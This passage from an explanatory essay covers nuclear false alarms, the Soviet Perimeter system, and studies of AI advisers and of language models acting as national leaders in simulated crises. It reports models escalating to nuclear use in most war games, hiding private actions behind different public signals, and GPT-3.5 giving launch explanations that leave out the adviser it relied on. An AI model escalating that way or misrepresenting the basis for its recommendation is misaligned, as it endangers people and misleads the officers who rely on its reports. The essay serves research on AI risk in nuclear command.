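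Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Training officers to distrust their screens makes them less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack, but it can also make them more likely to miss a real attack.

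### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had much less evidence than the American officers. In September 1983, he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that analysed data from satellites watching American missile fields. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. It soon reported more missiles, five in all, and the message changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

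Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made little sense to him. He also had no confirmation from radars or telescopes. He was not certain, but he called his commanders and reported a false alarm. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* attributes the alarm to sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, which the satellite Cosmos 1382 registered as missile launches. Engineers later rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

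At first, the small number of missiles was probably Petrov's best evidence of a false alarm, because the radars could not detect real missiles until they came within range. Suppose that one real attack in 1,000 would begin with about five missiles, but one false alarm in five would look like that. Seeing five missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 200. This assumes that the United States would not start a war with a small strike, perhaps against Moscow's leaders. According to Chatham House, Petrov also had reason to doubt the alarm because he knew from experience that Soviet warning systems were unreliable.

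Petrov used knowledge of American war plans that the program lacked. A programmer could have built that knowledge into the software by making it treat a small attack as suspicious, but nobody had done so. The system's designers were proud that it relied on computers instead of human assessment.

Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. He informed his superiors, and the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. Yet popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* claims that he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, and so averted retaliation.

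Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" because of that alarm. Officers at several higher levels, including the air defence forces and the General Staff, would have assessed the warning first. If they had all believed it, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command, which would have allowed a launch order to be sent but would not have launched anything. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. Many people assume otherwise because the United States had plans to launch on warning, meaning after sensors reported an attack but before any warhead landed.

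Chatham House researchers argue that Petrov calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, which would have unlocked the chain of command and prepared it for a launch order. This is compatible with most of Podvig's account, but they consider that step more dangerous than he does. It would have come during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, only weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

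A preliminary command can be reversed, and so can starting a bomber's engines. But the command removes one of the barriers to a nuclear launch, whereas a bomber with its engines running still needs the same orders before it can attack. Someone deciding how much evidence to require for a reversible step should therefore also consider which later safeguards it weakens.

Nobody can know what the Soviet leadership would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig's case is strong because it rests on how the Soviet command system worked, and the popular version is true only if several higher levels of command would also have failed. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, since Petrov could not know whether his superiors would catch the mistake.

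Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating protected the Soviet Union against false alarms far better than requiring satellites and radars to agree, because sunlight and faulty chips can trigger false warnings but can't cause nuclear explosions. However, the first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. That fear led Soviet engineers to develop a semi-automatic system called Perimeter.

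## Automatic nuclear retaliation: Perimeter and later proposals

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee Soviet retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. It entered service in January 1985, and Russia still has it. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a strike, known as "decapitation", in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on arms, said in an interview collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

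### How Perimeter works

The nuclear analyst Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, and the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview published by KPBS (2009), describe much the same sequence:

1. In a crisis, the military leadership in Moscow switches the system on. According to Blair, the General Staff does this by sending a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as a flash, radiation, a pressure wave or shaking ground.
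3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, it shuts down, because someone with authority is alive to decide.
4. If it can't, authority to launch passes to junior officers in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters. For about 30 minutes they fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order directly to the missiles, so local crews don't have to do anything.

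The last step, relaying the launch order by rocket, is the best documented. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. People who had designed and operated the system told Blair that the first was a command rocket, which had received its order from a radio station near Moscow. It relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The test showed that the Soviet Union could launch a missile this way without its crew, but it did not show whether a person or a program would give the original order.

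### How much of it was automatic

Blair and Thompson disagree about the fourth step. Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. In Thompson's account, an officer in the bunker decides. Former Soviet officials also contradicted one another when American researchers interviewed them in the early 1990s.

| Witness | Position | Account |
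|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | Fully automatic, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov | Engineer who helped to design the automatic trigger | The military leadership rejected the trigger, and it never became reality |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | Officials considered an automatic trigger but thought it too dangerous |
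| Vitaly Katayev | Central Committee adviser | In operation by the early 1980s, but not completely automatic |

Korobushin said there was "no need for anyone to push a button". But Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Korobushin himself had advised the chief of the General Staff to reject the automatic design. The records of both interviews are based on notes, not recordings, so Korobushin may have been describing that design rather than the system in service.

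*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) provides the best evidence because it draws on Soviet documents as well as memories. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on during a "threatening period", after telling the adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated in that mode. It is still unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post had.

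Those officers would be a weak check if they saw only the system's own indicators, because, like a Patriot operator who sees only the computer's label, they would have no new evidence. But they might hear radio broadcasts from a city that was supposedly destroyed, and they could also refuse to launch. By then, retaliation would save few if any Soviet lives, so an officer might see no point in killing millions of people, whereas a program would launch regardless. The possibility of refusal gives some protection against a false alarm but also makes retaliation less certain.

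### Why waiting for explosions is a stronger test

Unlike launch on warning, Perimeter requires signs of a nuclear explosion, so none of the faults behind the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 could have triggered it. Combining several kinds of sensor also makes false alarms less likely, since an earthquake can register on seismic sensors but not on radiation sensors.

When his interviewer asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied only that the system was off except in a crisis. If it were on for ten days in ten years, it could fail on about 1/365 as many days as a system that was always on. But those would be the days when an accident with a nuclear weapon, or a conventional attack on a command post, was most likely.

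Losing contact with the leadership adds less evidence of an attack than it seems to, because one nuclear explosion near Moscow, perhaps from an accident, could both set off the sensors and cut the lines to the General Staff. The sensors also can't identify the attacker. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single explosion, because they might have presumed it was an accident. Designers could make the system require explosions in several places, but it would then miss a small attack that killed the leaders.

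Thompson thinks Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. If radar indicated an attack and they had ten minutes to decide, they could switch Perimeter on and wait to find out whether the attack was real. He said, "My sense is that overall, it made us safer."

The action threshold shows why this could work. Suppose a leader thinks that launching because of a false alarm would be nine times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate. The threshold for launching on warning is then 90% confidence that the attack is real. If Perimeter would preserve nine-tenths of the ability to retaliate, holding back would sacrifice only a tenth of it, and the threshold would rise to about 99%, which requires evidence ten times as strong.

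Officers in a bunker can also provide this benefit, so a machine doesn't need to make the final decision. The United States relied on people for the same purpose. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

It is also uncertain how patient Soviet leaders would have been. Korobushin said the main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. By his figures, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, an order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and missiles would need 60 seconds to get ready. Leaders who took ten minutes to decide would have had less than three minutes to spare. Podvig agrees that the Soviet Union could technically have launched on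 warning, but thinks it would have been extremely risky with so little time.

### The case for automating retaliation

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need its own Dead Hand, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise their reasoning in *Out of the Loop*. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. An automated system would remove that reason to attack, because retaliation would not depend on anyone surviving or deciding quickly.

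Shorter missile flight times do leave leaders less time to decide. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023) reports that American planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves at most 25 minutes to detect it, assess the warning, reach the president and decide. A weapon that arrived in ten minutes would leave at most five.

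Automation might also make a threat easier to believe. A government gains nothing by retaliating after its country has been destroyed, and using nuclear weapons first invites its own destruction, so an enemy may doubt that it would do either. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, used the example of two mountaineers tied together to show how a threat could still work. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, which creates a real risk of an accident, and the other may give in to avoid it.

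Schwartz and Horowitz apply the same reasoning to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders who hand a launch decision to a computer similarly give up control. The program will carry out the threat even if that is irrational, unless its designers built in a reason not to.

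In 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its extreme by imagining an unstoppable computer that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that he invented it to ridicule the orthodox belief that any nuclear war would be total and automatic.

Automation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. According to Thompson, Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret even from their own arms negotiators, partly because the United States might otherwise have found a way to disable or trick it. A secret automatic system therefore risks a false launch without deterring anyone, but disclosing it makes it a target for sabotage.

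If leaders give up control over retaliation, they can't stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. They could instead keep a way to cancel the launch, but the easier it is to use, the less the automation deters an enemy.

Even specialists who favour more AI in nuclear forces have mostly rejected automated launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, argued in 2021 that "accountable humans" must make the moral judgement to use nuclear weapons. This objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people.

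Other critics expect the machine to make mistakes, because there is almost no data on nuclear war to train it with and its designers may build in their own fears. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. The biased estimates contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

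Schwartz and Horowitz note that nuclear weapons already appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory, the kind of attack that concerns Lowther and McGiffin. Automation could make more difference to threats that are otherwise hard to believe, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons against anyone who helps an invaded country.

### Automated threats and British opinion

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of this kind on members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces, without mentioning the use of nuclear weapons. They then read a version in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. The explicit threat took two forms: one in which people kept control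 of the launch, and one in which an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's attack.

In the two public studies, each participant read only one of the explicit threats. There were too few MPs to divide into groups, so each MP read both, in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the explicit threat under human control.

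| | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross Russia's line | Lower | Lower, but not significant | Support about 9 points lower |
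| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first study, the researchers told participants that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include an override.

Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia, even though they put the chance of a nuclear attack at roughly 39% with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for an automated system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

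Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. After the vague warning, 35% of participants in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Among MPs, the average estimate rose from 34.3% to 38.5% when the threat was explicit but under human control, and only to 39.1% when it was automated.

The study also removed a doubt that real leaders would have, by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a government would find this very hard to prove, since it would not show its enemies the source code. A government might also bluff about having switched on such a system. If the bluff worked, it would gain the bargaining advantage without risking a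 false launch, so even a large effect on opinion would not show that a country needs to build the system.

The 2026 article calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledges that the results were inconsistent. It still suggests that some governments, especially one losing a conventional war, may be tempted to build automatic retaliation systems. It advises NATO countries to rehearse their response but not to build their own. The experiments tested a threat made to protect a conquest, so they don't show whether a system like Perimeter would deter a nuclear attack.

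### Whether anyone could show that it was safe

An official Podvig interviewed said that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Showing that a system meets such a target is much harder than setting it.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much the system reduces the risk of attack. Suppose automation would reduce the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack by one in 10,000, and that a false launch would be as disastrous as the attack. Automation is then worthwhile only if it adds less than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a false launch. In 1979 and 1980, American officers dealt with about 98 possible-threat alarms a year. At that rate, an automated system would have to launch wrongly in response to no more than about one in a million such alarms.

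By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million alarms would cause a false launch would take about three million trials without one. At 98 alarms a year, those trials would take about 30,000 years. A system like Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions, should fail much less often, but it would also have far fewer real trials, because its sensors have never been tested in a real attack.

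In 1993, the engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and other safety-critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that testing could not establish the very low failure rates that the software in such systems needs. Building several versions of the program doesn't remove the difficulty. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 alarms and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million alarms. A tester could check each program's rate in about 3,000 trials. But two programs can share a mistaken assumption, so the tester would need millions of trials to confirm that they fail together that rarely.

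In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered a system that has worked without failure for a time t. If nothing else is known about its failure rate, the probability that it will work for a further time u is roughly t/(t + u). By this estimate, a launch system with 30 years of faultless service would have only an even chance of another 30 years without a failure. Knowing how engineers designed the system can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify enough when the required failure rate is extremely low.

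Simulated trials can't fill the gap, because past alarms came from faults nobody had modelled, such as the chip that wrote 2s. Falcone and colleagues add that simulated attacks depend on intelligence about enemy missiles, which may be wrong. A program trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

A warning system's everyday record can also make it seem better than it is. Falcone and colleagues point out that because attacks almost never happen, the system will correctly report "no attack" again and again, and its operators may come to trust it too much. A program that always reported "no attack" would have an equally good record but would miss every real attack.

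The same limit applies to people, but when a launch requires their approval, a broken link or an absent officer usually prevents it. Blair calls the message that activates Perimeter "fail deadly" because loss of contact is one of the system's conditions for launching.

### Automated forces on both sides

If two countries automated their forces, each system might react to the other before people could intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall in share prices that erased hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes.

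The crash shows that fast programs can interact to cause great harm that nobody intended. But trading programs react to one another constantly, while two systems like Perimeter would interact only after nuclear weapons had exploded. The comparison is much closer for systems that raise alert levels or launch on warning, because each side's preparations could trigger the other's system. The market also recovered, whereas a nuclear launch would cause irreversible harm.

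### Buying time with forces that survive

The pressure to decide within minutes depends partly on which weapons a country owns and how it plans to use them. If enough of its missiles would survive a first strike, its leaders can wait for proof. Podvig cites an estimate in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack. The military still expected the surviving launchers to destroy 80 targets in the United States, so it was not under pressure to launch its missiles before they could be destroyed.

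The United States adopted its option to launch under attack in 1979, when it feared that Soviet missiles could destroy its missile silos. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of the missiles in those silos would survive a first strike. Even so, presidents have kept the option. Records released by the National Security Archive (2019) show that insiders, including the White House adviser William Odom, criticised plans for prompt launch.

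Falcone and colleagues propose that the president should be able to order a delayed strike instead, then cancel it if the warning proves false. The order would remain valid if the president died or lost contact. This gives the president more time but shares a weakness with Perimeter, because silence from the leadership allows the launch to go ahead. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could fake an attack convincingly enough to obtain the order and then cut communications. They think the delay and alternative means of communication would reduce this risk. Requiring a second order after confirmed explosions would reduce it further, but someone with authority would have to survive to give it.

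Countries with vulnerable forces can argue that if they wait, they may lose the ability to retaliate. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first. This contradicts Podvig's account of Soviet planning, but a leader who believed it would have had a strong reason to act quickly. The worry about vulnerability persisted after the Cold War. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) argued that cutting the number of warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side would not make an accidental launch less likely, because Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

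For a small nuclear power facing a much stronger one, missing a real attack may therefore be very damaging. A system like Perimeter would not solve that problem, because it can replace dead leaders but can't launch missiles that the first strike has destroyed. A country whose missiles would not survive would have to automate launch on warning instead, and so rely on the kind of evidence that has produced false alarms before. Hiding some missiles on mobile launchers or submarines would let it wait, though this costs money and can take years.

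A rival's decisions also affect how much time a country has to decide. In an interview reported by Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that if the United States put missiles in Europe again, Russia would have no choice but to adopt a doctrine of striking first.

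## Experiments with AI advice and AI decisions in nuclear crises

Armed forces are more likely to use AI to advise commanders than to replace them, so a person could make the launch decision and still act on a machine's mistake. Some experiments test how people respond when an AI system warns of an attack, and these show how often people act on bad advice. Others have AI models play national leaders in simulated crises. These mostly show how readily the models escalate, not how often they would mistake a false alarm for an attack.

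### A false warning from an AI adviser

The experiment closest to Petrov's situation was a student's thesis project with 113 participants. Each participant read descriptions of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea was about to launch and to decide whether to strike first. All participants could see 25 early-warning indicators. Some also read a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system trained on military data, although the researcher controlled its content.

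After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look very dangerous, but the AI assessment gave a 67% chance of an attack and recommended striking first.

| Experience in the first four crises | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI adviser that was reliable each time | 31.4% |
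| AI adviser that was badly wrong once | 9.1% |

These percentages correspond to about 11 launches in the group with the reliable adviser and three or four in each of the other groups, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Four good assessments, like the record of four threat assessment conferences, are weak evidence of reliability. The adviser also used the same 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so its assessment was not independent evidence.

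Participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%, which implies that they considered a needless nuclear strike only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to strike first (0.61/0.39). Someone who fully believed the adviser's 67% estimate would launch with a 61% threshold but not with a 99% threshold. A high threshold therefore gives some protection against automation bias, though not when the adviser wrongly reports that an attack is certain.

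Seeing the adviser fail once was enough to remove its influence, and military training could easily include simulated failures. But the last crisis was a false alarm for every participant, so the experiment couldn't show whether the more sceptical ones would have ignored a correct warning. It also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

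About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. Real officers might be more careful because the consequences would be real, but they would also be under more stress and might have seen the system perform well for years. They would also be working with others and could check the warning with other command posts, as American officers did in 1980. The researcher randomly chose who saw the adviser fail, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that a good record makes people trust an adviser more, but it can't show what share of real commanders would launch.

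### How experience changes trust

A much larger study used a simpler task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

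People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most experience. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The top of the experience scale therefore mostly represents people who had used AI or heard a lot about it, and the study provides little evidence about experts.

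Kahn and Horowitz later repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier aircraft, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the public.

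The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers said the source was well tested, whether it was a person or a machine. The public hardly responded to this information. The source described as well tested was no more accurate in this experiment, so although paying attention to testing is sensible, a reassuring description can increase trust without any evidence behind it.

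Kahn and colleagues say military education and training with AI is a likely cause, but they did not test this directly. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls "algorithm aversion". That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it already matched the advice.

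Training people to question AI advice helps only if they know the advice came from an AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a case from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the US military. Forces prepared to intercept the ship, and some of the reporters' sources said aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

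People caught this mistake only after the false claim had passed through the military as an ordinary intelligence report. They had time to catch it because a ship moves slowly and they could cancel the operation until the last moment. Officers responding to a missile warning might have only a few minutes to find out where a claim came from.

### AI models as national leaders

The first experiments in which AI models made the decisions used systems that are now old. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and their co-authors let several language models run imaginary countries in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

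Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 games between the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

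At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield targets, in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule meant to simulate accidents replaced it with a more aggressive one.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this rule because accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Real accidents can also stop an order from getting through. In the games, an accident had a 5–15% chance of happening whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, including a threat. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and the post adds that Payne's totals for each type of action include them.

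According to the same post, even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or worse in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the much higher rate per game. A player with an 11% chance of using them each turn would use them at least once in roughly 85% of games of about average length (16 turns). News reports that gave only the rate per game made the models seem to use nuclear weapons constantly.

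Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that looks cautious in one test may be dangerous in another. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The deadline was also a fixed final turn, which differs from having ten minutes to check a warning.

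### One model, three very different results

Two studies from August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them crises in which a country had to decide how far to escalate. The models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to make the last move in a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch won the game immediately, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics.

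| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Lead a superpower over many turns | Answer a multiple-choice question about a crisis | Make one move in a board game |
| What counts as success | Defeating the opponent or finishing ahead | No correct answer | Winning, which a launch guarantees |
| Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 | 64% of games | Under 2% of answers | 93–100% of runs |

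The rates have different denominators, but they still differ enormously for a single model. Most of the difference must come from the tests' rules and wording, so none of these figures is a usable estimate of how often the model would recommend a real launch.

Even small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs with English instructions and in none with Japanese ones. Adding a sentence to the English instructions that told it to do all its reasoning in English raised the launch rate to 93%.

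The models in Jensen and colleagues' study also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. A command post could run a model several times and act only if the answers agreed, which would reduce random errors but would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

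### The missing test for false alarms

None of these three tests measures false positives, because none gives the model a warning known to be true or false. In Touchent's game, the model has exact information about the situation. Jensen and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers, since even experts disagree about them. Payne's accidents come closest to such a warning, because a model could be shown an opponent's move without being told that it was unintended. But his main results measure how far the models escalated, not how often they misjudged an accident.

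The thesis project gave two older models the same false warning as its human participants. With the AI adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Neither launched without it. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators themselves as alarming and didn't mention the adviser. An officer who read that explanation would have thought the sensor data supported a strike.

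No published test appears to give current models a realistic mixture of true and false attack warnings and count both kinds of mistake. Such a test should also let the model wait or ask for more data. Those are often the best responses to a doubtful alarm, and the multiple-choice benchmark did not offer them. Human officers should take the same test so that the model can be compared with the people it would advise.

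Even a very large test would leave a lot of uncertainty. Jensen and colleagues collected 380,560 answers. If that many independent trials produced no false alarms, the rule of three would put the false-positive rate below about one in 127,000, but the rare catastrophe required a rate of one in 10 million. Repeated answers to similar questions are also not independent. If a model's mistakes depended mainly on the scenario, the relevant sample size would be the 76 escalation scenarios, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 4%.

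### Whether AI could reduce false alarms

AI could still help in a warning system without recommending any action. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways it might help officers recognise a false alarm. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Another program could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or search sensor data for signs of a broken instrument. The Pentagon has also announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

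Some of these tools might have helped with the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. Better classification might have recognised the falling rocket body or the sunlight on clouds, and a check for unusual patterns might have caught the chip that wrote 2s. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have been harder to recognise as false, because its designers had made the data look real. Software would have had to check that data against the satellites and radars, as the officers did. Better detection would not have resolved the alarm of March 1980, because the Soviet missiles were real. Agahi argues more generally that judging whether a launch is a threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation, which an AI system may lack.

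Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that using AI in nuclear command would bring opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that this use of AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

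The main objection to using AI for early warning is that there are no real nuclear attacks to train or test it on. This is less serious for recognising rockets, because missile tests and space launches give engineers plenty of real examples to test a program on. Years of sensor records without an attack can also show how often it gives false alarms in peacetime. But those records can't show how many real attacks it would miss, or how often it would give false alarms during a war, when there are many more launches and an enemy may be trying to deceive it.

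Suppose a new filter removes nine out of ten false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the warnings of real attacks, each remaining alarm is 9.5 times as strong evidence of an attack as before. If it keeps only half of them, each alarm is five times as strong, but the system misses half of the attacks it used to detect. Peacetime records would look the same in both cases, and the realism of simulated attacks depends on their designers' assumptions.

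A more accurate AI could also make people less careful. In the thesis experiment, participants were about three and a half times as likely to act on a false warning when the adviser had always been reliable as when it had failed once. If officers reacted the same way, halving the false alarms would increase the number they acted on by about 70%, while removing nine out of ten would reduce it by about two-thirds. The experiment was small, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the AI would have to be much better to make a mistaken strike less likely. The false alarms that a good AI missed would also tend to be the most convincing.

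Officers might find those alarms especially hard to question. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a false positive could be devastating because the decisions of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, are hard to explain. Petrov could reason that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but an officer who sees only a network's 98% confidence score has no such detail to reason from.

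### Too much information and too little time

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI systems could help to cause a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis, worsening their psychological blind spots and speeding up each side's reactions to the other. They fear this overload even though combining data should, in principle, leave officers with less to read. On this view, keeping the final decision with a person is not enough, because the AI can damage that person's judgement before the decision is made.

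This argument is about how a war could start, not how likely one is, but it fits the time limits well. If officers have ten minutes and need two minutes to check a report against its source, they can check five reports. An AI system that sends them 50 may give them more evidence, but they will have to accept most of it unchecked.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that sirens and flashing red screens like the ones Petrov faced get an operator's attention but can also increase automation bias.

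Combining all the warning data into a single assessment would solve overload, but it could hide the evidence officers most need. In June 1980, disagreement between the displays and the sensors helped officers recognise the false attack. A system that combined those signals into one probability might have concealed that disagreement. A safer display would give the combined estimate and show separately what the satellites and each radar had detected, so that an officer could see within seconds whether the warning depended on a single source.

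## Rules that reserve the decision for a person

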